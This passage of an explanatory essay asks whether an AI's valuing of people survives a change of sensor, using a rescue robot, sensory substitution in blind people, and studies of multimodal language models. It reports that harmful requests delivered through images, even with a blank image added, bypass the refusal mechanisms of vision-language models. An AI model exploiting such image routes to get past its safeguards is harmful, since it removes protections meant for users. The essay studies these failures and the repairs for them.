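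They show that, with unlimited data and the right code length, each encoder's code is an invertible function of the content and of nothing else:

ĉ = h(c)

In other words, the code contains all the content and excludes everything that differs between the sensors. The function *h* can scramble the content, so "a person is here" need not have its own coordinate. A value function that learned from an older camera encoder won't work on the new codes. The engineers would have to either train a new value function or freeze the old camera encoder and train only the radio encoder. The theorem doesn't cover the second option.

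The team checked the result in simulations and then on computer-generated images with written descriptions. The codes preserved the content, which was an object's shape and position, as long as they had at least three or four dimensions. They mostly discarded the object's rotation and the background colour, which the text never mentioned. They should have discarded the wording of the text too, but another network could still identify the type of phrase from the code 48% to 80% of the time. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to the type of phrase being one of a fixed set of options, whereas the theorem assumes that every hidden cause varies continuously. Whether a person is present is a yes-or-no matter, so it doesn't fit that assumption either.

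The theorem implies that contrastive training would harmlessly remove the jacket's colour from the rescue robot's codes, but might also remove the heartbeat. The heartbeat may be the best evidence that a motionless person is alive, and the camera can't record it. The codes would still show whether someone is alive only if the camera images in the training pairs also showed this, for example through movement.

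The theorem also requires both recordings to have the same content, and Daunhawer and colleagues list occlusion as one way this can fail. If a slab hides the volunteer from the camera, the loss pulls the code for a breathing body towards the code for a slab, just as the camera model's label did.

The loss also treats every other recording in the batch as a mismatch, even if it shows nearly the same thing. Two people lying in the same position should have similar codes, but training pushes those codes apart. When Zhang and colleagues align poses with radar echoes, they reduce this penalty for similar poses to as little as a quarter of its normal size. If each volunteer lies in a different room, the encoders could match images to echoes by the shape of the room and learn little about the people. To prevent this, the engineers could record the same room with and without someone in it.

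### Does a robot's behaviour survive the swap?

*TactX* (Park, Bhadang and colleagues, 2026) tested contrastive training on real robots with three kinds of touch sensor. One films how a soft surface deforms, one measures changes in a magnetic field, and one measures pressure through electrical resistance. Their readings range from 15 numbers to an image of 224 by 224 pixels. To get paired readings, the researchers put a different sensor on each finger of a gripper and squeezed the same object with both. They combined the contrastive loss with a second loss that trains the model to rebuild both sensors' readings from each code, which helps keep information that contrastive training might discard.

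They then trained robots to do tasks such as inserting a plug or wiping a board with one sensor, and tested them with another. Robots that used the shared codes succeeded 45.9% of the time on average, compared with 27.5% for robots that used only their ordinary cameras. With the sensor unchanged, robots that used the shared codes succeeded about 81% of the time, so changing the sensor still lowered their success rate by about 35 percentage points.

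The codes may have caused only part of that loss. The success rate of the camera-only robots also fell, from about 63% to 27.5%, even though they never used the touch readings. Changing the sensor must therefore have made the tasks harder in some other way, perhaps because the new fingertips looked or gripped differently. An engineer who replaces a rescue robot's camera could similarly blame the encoder for a failure caused by the new hardware.

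The results also depended on the direction of the swap. Robots succeeded 23% of the time when they moved from the magnetic sensor to the pressure sensor, and 49% of the time when they moved the other way. Park and colleagues suggest that a policy does better if it learns from the more detailed sensor. That would favor a robot that learns from a camera, but the third sensor doesn't fit the pattern. It gives by far the most detailed readings, yet robots did better when they moved to it (53% and 77%) than when they moved away from it (42% and 31%).

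Linking two sensors through a third could make paired data much easier to collect. The researchers trained a version of the system on pairs that linked the film-based sensor and the pressure sensor each to the magnetic one, but never to each other. The codes for similar contacts still had an average cosine similarity of 0.928. A rescue robot's engineers might likewise link the camera to the radio through a thermal camera, which can detect people in smoke. This wouldn't help with people under concrete, because a thermal camera can't detect them either.

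Park and colleagues recorded their pairs while the gripper held objects still, and the robots could fail when contact involved a lot of sliding. More generally, the shared codes may be least reliable in situations nobody recorded with both sensors.

### Turning readings into pictures or words

Instead of training a new encoder, engineers can convert the radio's readings into something the old one already accepts. The robot in *MuseVLA* does this for heat, radar and sound. A thermal camera produces a grid of temperatures, which the software only has to colour in. A radar or microphone array needs another step, because each of its elements records a wave with a strength *a* and a phase *φ*. For every direction, the software corrects for the different times at which a wave from that direction would reach the elements, adds up the results and calculates their power:

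P(direction) = 20 log₁₀ | Σₖ aₖ exp(i(φₖ − Δₖ)) |

Here Δₖ is the correction for element *k*. The software then assigns a colour to each level of power to produce an ordinary colour image. This conversion uses fixed formulas and needs no paired data.

Converting radar data into an image can remove the information the robot needs. Suppose a radar with a wavelength of 5 centimetres points at someone whose chest moves 5 millimetres with each breath. The signal travels there and back, so its path changes by 10 millimetres, a fifth of a wavelength, and its phase shifts by 72 degrees. But its power stays almost the same if nothing else reflects from that direction, so an image of the power might show both the breathing person and a slab as steady patches of colour. Zhang and colleagues warn that radar images can lose phase information, and work with the raw echoes instead.

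The temperature range that the colours represent also matters. *MuseVLA* gives a range of 0 to 60°C for its thermal images. Skin at 34°C stands out clearly against rubble at 15°C because the difference covers about a third of that range. If the sun has warmed the rubble to 32°C, the difference covers only a thirtieth. Near a fire, everything above 60°C would be shown in the same colour.

Even in a good heatmap, a buried person appears as a coloured patch, which is out of distribution for a value function that learned from pictures of faces and limbs. Engineers could train a network to turn radio echoes into realistic photographs, in which the old encoder would easily recognise a person. But the network would have to make up the face, and a robot that prioritised people in distress might then rank casualties by expressions the network had made up.

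Words avoid this problem, since a description can leave out what the radio doesn't detect. *Teaching Foundation Models to Read mmWave* connects its radar encoder to a language model that describes what people are doing and answers questions about it. Engineers can read these descriptions and compare them with what happened, which they can't do with a list of numbers. But a description may also omit things the radio did detect. "A person is lying on the floor" could describe someone asleep or someone whose breathing is getting weaker, and a planner that reads only the sentence can't distinguish the two.

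A language model is trained on a lot of text about people and how to treat them, so a radio sensor that outputs the word "person" lets it use what it learned. The model may not behave as carefully as it would if a user had typed the word, and researchers have tested this on models that accept images and sound as well as text.

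## Does recognising a human bring the caring with it?

An AI could recognise humans perfectly through a new sensor and still respond to them more weakly than it did through the old one. Some blind adults have been in a similar position. They learned to perceive faces through their skin, and a few have described perceiving someone they loved that way.

### Can people recognise things through a new sense?

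In the seventeenth century, the philosopher William Molyneux sent John Locke a question. Suppose a man born blind has learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If he gains his sight, can he tell which is which just by looking? Molyneux and Locke both thought he couldn't, because he knows how a corner feels but hasn't yet learned what one looks like. Gottfried Leibniz disagreed. He thought the man could work out the answer because seen and felt shapes both have extension in space.

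Suitable people are rare, because doctors in rich countries treat curable blindness in infancy. Researchers with Project Prakash, which finds and treats blind children in India, published a careful test in 2011. Their five patients were 8 to 17 years old and had never been able to see shapes. Within two days of each patient's first eye operation, the researchers presented a large, simple block, then the same block next to a different one, and asked which of the two matched the first. Patients were right 98% of the time when they felt the blocks both times, and 92% of the time when they looked both times. When they felt the first block and then had to pick it out by sight, they were right 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

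The link formed quickly, however. The researchers retested three of the patients after five days, seven days and about five months. With new blocks and no training in between, these patients scored between 80% and 90%. That is encouraging for the rescue robot, but the patients had spent the time looking at things while they handled them, which gave them a lot of paired data. The researchers left open whether the link would have formed if the patients had never seen and touched the same thing at the same time.

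Chicks may not need such a period. In 2024, researchers hatched chicks in total darkness and left them for 24 hours with objects that were either smooth or bumpy. When the chicks first saw light, those that had touched smooth objects approached smooth objects much more often than those that had touched bumpy ones. Something like a value carried over from touch to sight, because the chicks moved towards what they already knew. But a chick may hatch with a link between touch and sight, while a robot has no such link between camera and radio unless its engineers build one.

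With training, people can recognise other people through an artificial sense. In the 1960s, the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita began building devices that pass a camera's picture to the skin. A grid of 100 to 1,032 small stimulators on the back, abdomen or thigh vibrates or gives electrical pulses in the pattern of the picture. *Seeing with the Brain* (Bach-y-Rita, Tyler and Kaczmarek, 2003) reports that trained blind users perceived objects out in space, not on their skin. They could recognise faces, and could bat a ball rolling off a table with over 95% accuracy.

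Later devices turn pictures into sound. Striem-Amit and Amedi (2014), in *Visual Cortex Extrastriate Body-Selective Area Activation in Congenitally Blind People*, used brain scans to study a region of the visual cortex that responds to human bodies. According to *The Sound of Vision Project*, seven people blind from birth trained for about 70 hours, including ten on body shapes. They then sorted images into categories with about 80% accuracy, and some could also work out a body's posture. The sounds activated the same region that pictures activate in sighted people.

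Studies of faces found a similar result. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Congenitally blind adults can learn to identify face-shapes via auditory sensory substitution*, taught experienced users to identify cartoon faces by sound. In *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution* (2022), the same researchers found that brain regions that respond to faces responded more strongly to the trained faces than to other images conveyed by the device. *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* reports activity in one of these regions when blind people listened to schematic faces.

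This is roughly what the robot's engineers want from a radio encoder, since a new input reaches a part of the system that already deals with people. But in sighted people, the body region also responds when they move their own limbs. According to *Loss of action-related function and connectivity in the blind extrastriate body area*, the region keeps its role in perception in people blind from birth but doesn't develop this response to movement. Moving a limb is very different from acting for someone else's sake, but the result is a reason not to assume that everything connected to a concept will work once recognition does.

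### A face without a feeling

The users of Bach-y-Rita's devices could perceive the face of a wife or girlfriend, but they found the experience unpleasant because the face "did not convey an affective message". Erotic pictures had no emotional effect on them either. Bach-y-Rita and colleagues write that the users were "very disappointed".

The device can't be the whole explanation, because something similar has happened to people who gained the use of their own eyes. Suarez, Acosta Navas and colleagues discuss one of them, S.B., in *Sensory Substitution and Non-Sensory Feelings*. He lost his sight at ten months and regained it through surgery at 52. He learned to recognise objects very well and could read a clock within days. He could recognise facial expressions, but they carried no emotional message for him. Sightseeing bored him, and he preferred to sit in the dark.

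Children have reacted differently. Bach-y-Rita and colleagues mention a blind infant who recognised a toy through such a device, smiled and reached for it, and a blind ten-year-old who was enchanted by a flickering candle flame. Elsewhere, Bach-y-Rita describes an infant who smiled as its mother approached.

All of these reports are anecdotes. The account of the wives and girlfriends is a few sentences long and doesn't give the number of users, their hours of practice or any measurement of what anyone felt. S.B. was a single patient, and the psychologists who described him first met him 48 days after his first operation. The infant's smile is hard to interpret because babies smile for many reasons.

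Human feelings are also only an analogy for a value function, and the analogy could mislead here. The husband who felt nothing at the pattern on his back presumably still loved his wife. If the device had shown him that she was in a burning room, he would have gone in. His disappointment also suggests that he loved her, because he expected a feeling and missed it. He had lost an immediate response, but he valued her because of years of her voice and company, and he could still draw on that by reasoning that this was his wife and that he loved her.

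An AI may not have this second route. The robot in the toy example at the start computes its value directly from the encoder's output, so when that number is wrong, the robot has no other information to correct it. A system that also represents "this is a person" in its world model, and plans using the general knowledge that people matter, might act well even when its immediate response is weak.

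In Capgras syndrome, patients see a close relative's face but feel no familiarity, so they conclude that the relative is an impostor. A robot could make a similar mistake if it had learned that people always score highly and treated a low score as evidence that the thing in front of it wasn't a person.

The response can also occur without the recognition. *Neural correlates of body and face perception* describes a patient left clinically blind across the whole visual field by damage to the visual cortex on both sides. Pictures of bodies and faces still activated the patient's amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. This doesn't prove that the patient felt anything, but together with Capgras syndrome, it suggests that human brains recognise people and respond to them through partly separate routes.

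### Why might the feeling be missing?

There are three main explanations for what the blind users reported, and they would call for different remedies in a robot.

The picture may have been too blurred. Suarez and colleagues cite a test in which users had an average acuity of 20/860 without training and 20/430 with it. Someone with 20/430 vision must stand 20 feet from a letter that a person with normal sight can read at 430 feet. At one metre, details smaller than about 6 millimetres merge, so a user might make out a mouth but miss a faint smile. If blur is the cause, the robot needs a radio sensor with higher resolution.

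Blur can't explain everything, because a candle flame delighted a child through the same kind of device. Later devices also do better. Striem-Amit's doctoral thesis reports that blind people who listened to images could exceed the World Health Organization's acuity threshold for blindness, which is 20/400, though the picture may not have been much clearer.

Suarez and colleagues also argue that a perfect picture might not be enough. By one estimate, people take in about 40 bits of information per second through vision and only about 1 through smell, so a visual display could carry everything the nose detects. Yet watching the display seems unlikely to give anyone the pleasure of smelling a rose. In *Can normal non-sensory feelings be generated through sensory substitution?*, a report on a 2013 conference, Connolly, Acosta Navas and colleagues doubt that more training would supply the pleasure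 either. But smell may be a special case, because its pleasure could depend on the nose itself. Affection for a wife doesn't belong to any one sense, and the value the robot places on people is more like that affection because it is learned.

Bach-y-Rita thought that the users needed more experience. He compared them to adults who learn a second language and find that its swear words have little force. At the conference, the researcher Malika Auvray likewise suggested that further training might produce the missing feelings. The children's reactions fit this explanation, since they started young, although a candle flame might enchant any child who had never perceived one before. The obvious test would be to measure whether feelings grew with hours of use, but nobody in these accounts did so.

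A third possible explanation is that the users practised alone. Suarez and colleagues cite researchers who think such feelings depend on a shared history with other people, and point out that blind users usually work with these devices by themselves. A man who practises on photographs learns which pattern goes with which name. If he wore the device at home for a year, he would perceive the pattern of his wife's face just before he heard her talk and joke or felt her hand on his arm.

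The standard learning rule for value functions gives a reason to take this seriously. After each step, the robot adjusts the value of the state *s* it was in, using the reward *r* it received and the value of the next state *s′*:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the radio echo of a person starts with a value of 1, each exercise ends with a rescue worth 10, and α is 0.5. After one rescue the echo's value is 5.5, after two it is 7.75, and after four it is about 9.4. A robot that spends the same time learning to label echoes as "person" never makes these adjustments, so the echo's value stays at 1 however accurate the labels become. On this view, the engineers should let the robot act on what its radio detects during exercises and reward it for what happens to the volunteers.

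Suarez and colleagues propose a more direct fix for blind users. Someone who perceives a lilac and feels nothing could tell the device that lilacs should be pleasant, and it would then add a pleasant sound to them. They acknowledge that the user might enjoy the sound rather than the lilac. Engineers who add 10 points whenever the radio's label reads "person" run the same risk, because the robot could come to value the label rather than the person.

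### Language models that learned to see

AI models that accept images allow a better-controlled test, because developers usually build them in much the same way as the rescue robot's upgrade. They start with a language model that has already been trained on text, including on when to refuse a harmful request. Then they add an image encoder and a small connecting network that converts the encoder's codes into input the language model can read. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers typically train only the connecting network at first, on captioned pictures, and then train all the parts together on tasks such as answering questions about pictures. If refusal came automatically with understanding, the finished model would refuse a harmful request equally often whether it came as text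 or as an image.

Refusal is only a proxy for care. A model may refuse because a request resembles others it learned to refuse, without regard for who might be hurt. Caring for someone also usually means doing something for them, and what a model says can differ from what it does. But refusals are easy to count, and developers instilled them mainly through one kind of input.

*MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 972 harmful requests expressed in text alone with the same requests expressed through text and an image.

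| Model | Refused as text | Refused with an image | Share of refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 41.6% | 0.6% | 99% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0% | 49.8% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% | 31% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% | 32% |

The refusal rate fell by an average of 31.61 percentage points for the four open models at the top, by 26.02 points for GPT-5.4-mini and by 22.12 points for Gemini-3-Flash. The last two are small commercial models, and more capable ones may do better. The models that refused most reliably in text kept more of their refusals, but each still lost about a third of them.

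To check whether the open models had understood the pictures, Zhang and colleagues looked at the answers the models gave when they failed to refuse. On average, 92% of these answers engaged with the harmful request at least in part, and only 7% were off topic. The models had mostly understood what the user wanted, just as the blind users knew whose face they were perceiving, but in both cases the usual response didn't follow.

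In the published examples, the picture contains the key phrase in writing, so the model only has to read it, which it couldn't do with a radio echo. The models had also trained on far more captioned pictures than the number of radio echoes anyone could record from rubble. The robot faces a much harder change of modality than these models did, which makes the size of the drop more worrying.

### Are the refusals lost or bypassed?

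A model might fail to refuse because adding images damaged the mechanism that produces its refusals, or because that mechanism is intact but no longer triggered. This matters for the rescue robot because engineers would have to reteach a damaged value, but if the value were intact, they would only have to correct the codes that reach it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by looking inside the open models. At a chosen layer, a model represents its input so far as a long list of numbers, e(x). They averaged e(x) over harmful text requests that the model refused, then subtracted the average over harmless text requests. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction *d* that points from "harmless" towards "refuse".

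They then took harmless requests, pushed their codes a distance *m* along this direction,

e(x) + m × d

and searched for the smallest *m* at which the model switched from answering to refusing. The median over 20 requests, τ, served as their estimate of the refusal boundary. They measured it separately for text and for text with images, since the distance differs even though the direction is the same.

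Suppose the model refuses requests with a code above 5. A harmful request in text might have a code of 7, so the model refuses it. The same request with an image might have a code of 3, so the model answers it. If the refusal mechanism is intact, pushing the code from 3 to above 5 should bring the refusal back.

The researchers tested the push on 50 harmless requests with images for each model. A push of length τ towards the boundary made the models refuse between 68% and 92% of them. That rate partly reflects the choice of τ, a distance that flips about half of such requests, so the controls are stronger evidence. A push of the same length in the opposite direction caused refusals at most 8% of the time, and a push at right angles at most 18%. Disturbing the codes was therefore not enough to cause this many refusals, and the direction found in text still controlled refusals when an image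 was present.

Most harmful requests with images fell outside the models' refusal region. For Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of the text requests were inside it, compared with 43% of the same requests with images. For LLaVA, the share fell from 32% to zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models still have their safety mechanism but that requests with images bypass it.

This matches the robot in the toy example, whose value function was unchanged while the radio encoder assigned the wrong codes to people. It also fits an odd finding that Yang and colleagues mention, that even a blank or irrelevant image can lead a model to answer a harmful request it would refuse in text. A blank image can change how the model represents the request internally without changing what the request means.

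### Can engineers restore the response?

If the boundary is still there, engineers can train the model to put harmful requests back inside it. Let δ be how far a request lies past the boundary, with negative values for requests that fall short. For harmful requests with images, Zhang and colleagues minimise

0.5 × log(1 + exp(−δ)) + 0.05 × max(0, δ)²

The first term is large when a request falls short of the boundary. The second grows when a request goes too far past it, which could garble the model's answers. With these weights, the total is lowest about 1.2 units inside the boundary. A separate step keeps the codes of harmless requests close to where they were.

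The training used only 200 pairs of requests. The four models then refused an average of 99.8% of the other 772 harmful requests with images, and their scores on two tests of general ability fell by less than 2%. They also refused at most 3.3% of harmless requests, which matters because a model can refuse every harmful request by refusing everything. Models using one rival method refused all the harmful requests, but they also refused many harmless ones. A robot would have the same flaw if it treated every echo as a person.

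The exact size of the improvement is hard to state because the untreated LLaVA's refusal rate differed between the two comparisons. It refused 25% of the 772 requests (about 196) in this one and only 6 of all 972 in the earlier one, presumably because the researchers counted refusals differently. But the repaired models refused nearly everything, so the improvement is large from either starting point.

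The repair was less effective outside its training data. On a set of risky everyday situations, it raised the average refusal rate from 24% to only 75%. Later training could also weaken it. After the researchers trained the repaired models on 1,000 ordinary prompts about images, refusals of the original kind of harmful request fell to 83%. The rescue robot's engineers would have to recheck its response to people after every update, even updates unrelated to people.

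When the researchers retrained only the network connecting the image encoder to the language model, using the same 200 pairs, the refusal rate reached 71%. This resembles fitting a radio encoder to a frozen value function, so the result bears on which parts of the robot to freeze. Retraining only the connecting network worked less well than adjusting the language model itself, but the two methods also had different training objectives, so freezing the language model may not be the only reason.

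### Would it help to close the modality gap?

The modality gap is the distance between a model's internal codes for the same content in different modalities. Yang and colleagues tested whether models with a larger gap are less safe. They used a measure that compares the whole cloud of image codes with the whole cloud of text codes at every layer *k*:

gap = log Σₖ FID(image codesₖ, text codesₖ)

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures the gap between two clouds of points, and is zero when they have the same average and the same spread. Across the roughly five open models examined, FID had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of unsafe answers to harmful prompts. This is weak evidence, because five unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation at least that far from zero nearly one time in five.

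Their experiment is better evidence. While training the connecting network on captioned pictures, they added a penalty for the average squared distance between a picture's codes and its caption's codes. In one ordinary model, image codes had been more than 30 times as far from text codes as text codes were from one another. The penalty brought image and text codes much closer together and lowered the rate of unsafe answers by up to 16.3% without hurting general performance. It involved no examples of harmful requests, so it can't have taught the model what to refuse. It seems to have made the model more likely to refuse, when given images, what it had already learned to refuse in text.

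However, even a gap of zero doesn't guarantee safety. In the toy example, the camera encoder and the unfitted radio encoder use the same two codes but swap which one means a person. If each sensor records equal numbers of people and heaps of rubble, the two clouds of codes are identical and the measured gap is zero, yet the robot using the radio encoder still values rubble above people. An engineer who checked only whether the clouds overlapped would approve the radio encoder.

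Yang and colleagues' penalty is less prone to this error because it compares each picture with its own caption. But it compares every part of the picture with every word, so in a picture of a person lying on rubble, it pulls the code for the person towards "rubble" as well as "person". For a robot, it would be safer to match the parts of the scene that contain people separately.

### Does the model notice the danger and ignore it?

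A harder test uses harmless text and puts the danger only in the picture, or in the combination of the two. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* that a model responded safely 98.3% of the time when the text expressed the hazard, but only 53.3% of the time when the picture did.

They read 200 of the failures. In 37% of them, the model seemed to miss the hazard. In the other 63%, it responded to the hazardous thing without recognising that helping might be dangerous. For example, it correctly identified a weapon in the picture, began with a standard precaution for handling it, and gave the practical advice the user wanted without questioning the request. In terms of the robot's three tasks, most of the failures were in responding to what the model had recognised, and the rest were in recognition.

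One of their examples tests something closer to care than refusing a harmful request. A user asks how to invite a musical friend to play a piano duet with both hands, and the picture suggests the friend may not be able to use both hands. The model writes a cheerful invitation. A considerate person would notice the problem and suggest something else, even though no rule about harmful requests requires it.

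Xiao and colleagues compared how the models internally encoded requests that had the same picture and intent but different wording, either openly harmful or innocent. The codes for the two wordings were close together on an axis that tracks meaning but far apart on an axis that tracks refusal. Harmful words received 16% of the model's attention to text, while the hazardous parts of pictures received 3% of its attention to images. Some of that difference is expected, because a picture usually has many more parts than a short question has words.

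The researchers then tried to extend the model's concern about harmful text to risky pictures. They averaged the internal codes for openly harmful text that the model refused, subtracted the average for risky pictures that it failed to refuse, and added the difference to the codes of risky pictures. This made refusals more likely, but at most layers it also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. At certain earlier layers, it affected risky pictures much more than harmless ones. Xiao and colleagues started from such a layer and refined the added signal with 300 risky and 217 harmless examples, without changing the model's weights.

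The refined signal cut Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of unsafe answers from 34% to 1.5% on the dataset that had supplied the risky examples. On another dataset, where the danger lies only in the combination of text and picture, the rate fell from 47% to 20%. The share of answers there that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70%, so the model wasn't simply refusing more often. The method also improved three other families of models, but the researchers warn that it depends on a model already refusing reliably in text, since otherwise there is little to transfer.

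Adding the signal also made the models pay more attention to the hazardous parts of the picture. Concern can therefore lead a system to look more closely, as well as follow from recognition. A rescue robot that places little value on what its radio detects may spend little effort on a faint echo, and so fail to discover that the echo comes from a person.

The robot's engineers could try the same method. They would average the codes for camera scenes in which the robot protects someone, subtract the average for radio scenes in which it drives past someone, and add the difference to the radio's codes. They would need radio recordings in which they knew where the people were. They would also have to choose how strongly to add the difference, because the robot would still drive past people if it were too weak and would stop for dripping pipes that move a little like a breathing chest if it were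 too strong.

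## What should the AI do when it cannot tell whether a signal is a person?

How readily a robot should stop for a faint echo depends on how likely the echo is to come from a person and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If it stops for every echo, it will spend hours on dripping pipes, and if it stops too rarely, it will eventually drive over someone. The robot might also know that something under a slab is warm and breathing, but be unsure whether that is the kind of thing its trainers rewarded it for protecting. A better radar would reduce the doubt about what is under the slab, but not the doubt about what the trainers meant.

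### How sure should the robot be before it drives on?

Suppose the robot is about to cross a stretch of rubble. Crossing gains 10 points, harming a person costs 10,000, and stopping is worth nothing. If p is the probability that someone is in the way, then

expected value of crossing = 10 − 10,000p

This is negative when p is above 0.001, so the robot should stop whenever the chance of a person exceeds 0.1%. At 2%, the expected loss from harming someone is 200, which is twenty times the gain, so the robot should stop even though there is a 98% chance that nobody is there. The planner therefore needs the radio model to output the probability of a person, not only its best guess, "rubble".

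Such a low threshold produces many false alarms. Suppose there is a person in one stretch out of 2,000, and the radio raises an alarm for 95% of people and 5% of empty stretches. After an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives

P(person | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.0005) / (0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.9995) ≈ 0.94%

That is well above 0.1%, so the robot stops at every alarm. Over 2,000 stretches it stops about 101 times, and about 100 of those stops are false alarms. The caution is still worthwhile on these numbers, because the robot gives up about 1,000 points to avoid an expected loss of 9,500.

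However, if each stop takes ten minutes, 100 false alarms use up nearly 17 hours, and other casualties may be waiting. Suppose the robot is on its way to a known casualty whose chance of survival falls by one percentage point with every stop. If that life is also worth 10,000 points, each stop loses 100 points on top of the 10 for crossing. The threshold rises to 1.1%, so at 0.94% the robot should drive on. A rule of always stopping for a possible person leaves out the people the robot fails to reach, even though it sounds more caring.

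A second reading is often better than either choice. If it is independent of the first, it would clear about 95 of the 100 false alarms. The probability of a person falls to 0.05% if the second reading raises no alarm, and the robot can cross. It rises to 15% if there is another alarm. But a pipe whose drip resembles a breathing chest will probably set off the alarm again, so the robot should change something first, for example by moving to another angle or calling out and listening for an answer.

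### What if the probability is wrong?

These calculations are only as accurate as the probability the robot puts into them, and that probability is least reliable when the sensor is new. Suppose the radio model gives a 0.05% chance of a person for one kind of motionless echo, when 2% of such echoes really come from people. The robot calculates an expected value of 5 points for crossing and drives on, but the true expected value is −190. Engineers could raise the penalty for harming someone to 100,000 points, which would make the robot stop here, but it would also stop everywhere else that the model reports a chance above 0.01%.

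The model's probabilities can be accurate on average but too low for the echoes most likely to come from people. Suppose it gives each of 10,000 echoes a 0.05% chance of being a person, and five turn out to be people, as predicted. If all five are among the 250 echoes from people-sized objects that lie still, the rate in that group is 2%, and the robot should have stopped for all 250.

Average accuracy can hide a similar problem. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) examines standard tests in which image models that do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too. It reports that this pattern, which seems to show that misleading correlations do little harm in practice, often comes from averaging over very different examples. Within the same tests, the pattern breaks down for coherent groups of examples. A radio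 model that does well on rubble overall could likewise do badly on people who lie still.

Checking a small probability also takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 echoes of a given kind comes from a person, engineers would need to check about 3,000 such echoes and find no people.

### When the features of a person come apart

Even a well-calibrated robot needs to know what its probability estimates refer to. In its camera footage, a human shape, warmth, movement and breathing nearly always occurred together, so it never had to work out which of them mattered. It has to do so in the rubble, where they occur separately.

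Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when an AI moves to a new model of the world, features that used to occur together no longer do, and a goal that refers to the old features no longer has a clear meaning. He told AXRP that such changes lie on a continuum, from the question of whether a car in a new colour is still a car to a revolution in physics. A new sensor falls somewhere between the two.

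In his formalism, a model has three parts, M = (F, E, Q):

- F is a set of features, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas.
- E is the set of environments in which the model is supposed to hold, such as ordinary temperatures and pressures.
- Q is a set of probabilities that lets the AI predict some features from others, as the gas laws do.

The rescue robot's old model might have the single feature "human shape", with good camera footage as its environments. The new one adds "breathing", and its environments include rubble and manikins. A map q takes each new description of a scene like those in the footage back to the old description, in this case by leaving out the breathing. If R is the old reward, a new reward R* counts as a rewriting of it (Armstrong's word is "refactoring") when

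R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every such scene e. Suppose R gives 10 for a human shape, and every human shape in the footage was breathing. Then a reward for shapes is a valid rewriting, a reward for breathing is another, and so is any mixture:

R* = 10 × [a × shape + (1 − a) × breathing]

where shape and breathing are each 1 or 0, and *a* is between 0 and 1. On the old footage these all give the same answer. For a person under a slab, who is breathing but has no visible shape, they give 10 × (1 − a), which could be anything from 0 to 10.

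Armstrong says that a reward splinters when it has no simple rewriting in the new model, or when it has several that disagree about situations that are possible in the new model. Without "simple", every reward would splinter, because a rule like "10 for every human shape except the next one" also fits the old footage. He acknowledges that the definition relies on loose terms like "simple". New features are harmless unless they make the rewritings disagree. For example, if breathing and a visible human shape still always occurred together in the new environments, it wouldn't matter which rewriting the robot used.

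He also suggests a way to measure how serious a disagreement is. Give each candidate reward r a weight w(r), which is higher if the candidate is simple and fits the training data. Let m(r) be the best expected score the AI could get by pursuing r. Then

splintering = Σ w(r) m(r) − m(Σ w(r) r)

The first term is what the AI could achieve if it pursued each candidate separately, and the second is the best it can do for all of them at once. Suppose the robot has enough power for one trip, with a manikin in the open to its left and someone breathing under a slab to its right. The candidates are "shape" and "breathing", each with a weight of 0.5. Either could score 10 if pursued alone, so the first term is 10. But a single trip would satisfy only one candidate, so the second term is 5 and the splintering is 5. If there were also a visibly breathing person in plain view, a trip to that person would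 score 10 on both candidates. The splintering would then be zero, and the robot could choose that trip without knowing what its reward meant.

His examples also suggest a precaution for robots that go through several upgrades. Suppose the camera robot first works in rubble and concludes that it should value human shapes there too. When engineers later add the radio, the reward seems to be unambiguously about shapes. But the people in the original footage also breathed, so the footage supports a reward for either shapes or breathing. The robot should therefore reinterpret its original training data after every upgrade, because an earlier reinterpretation may have discarded the right answer.

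### Generating several candidates

Armstrong uses "concept extrapolation" to mean extending a concept safely to situations where the features that used to occur together no longer do. In the approach he and his colleagues developed, the AI works out several candidate meanings, then chooses cautiously among them or asks. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, introduces the idea with an apocryphal story about a vision system trained to find tanks in forests. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on overcast days, so the system learned to recognise the weather. If it had produced both "tank" and "sunny" as candidates, its makers could have picked the right one.

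*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation* describes how Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong worked on this, turned the task into a test. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has "SAD", so a system trained on them could be learning to read either expressions or text. The system also gets unlabelled images, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". From these it has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for text, without being told that those are the two possibilities.

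The test is harder when fewer of the unlabelled images are mismatched. With 10% mismatched, the company's best method was 92.5% accurate. Its average score from 0% to 30% mismatched was 0.903, where 1 is perfect. These scores are less impressive than they look, because mostly random behaviour can reach 75%. One commenter thought the task was closer to sorting images into groups than to handling unfamiliar situations. A program could sort the unlabelled images into four clusters, find the two that match the labelled images, and build both classifiers from there.

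The unlabelled data also determine which candidates the system considers. Armstrong's images show one digit above another, and those with a zero above a one lead the system to separate top from bottom. If the images instead combined the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the system would learn to separate left from right. The rescue robot will therefore separate "human shape" from "breathing" only if some of its recordings contain one without the other. Recordings of volunteers in the open would not be enough, because they contain both.

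Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, published a general method. For two candidates, it works like this:

1. Two classifiers learn from the same labelled examples, so they agree on those.
2. For each unlabelled example x, the system calculates how likely the classifiers are to disagree, for instance p₁(yes | x) × p₂(no | x).
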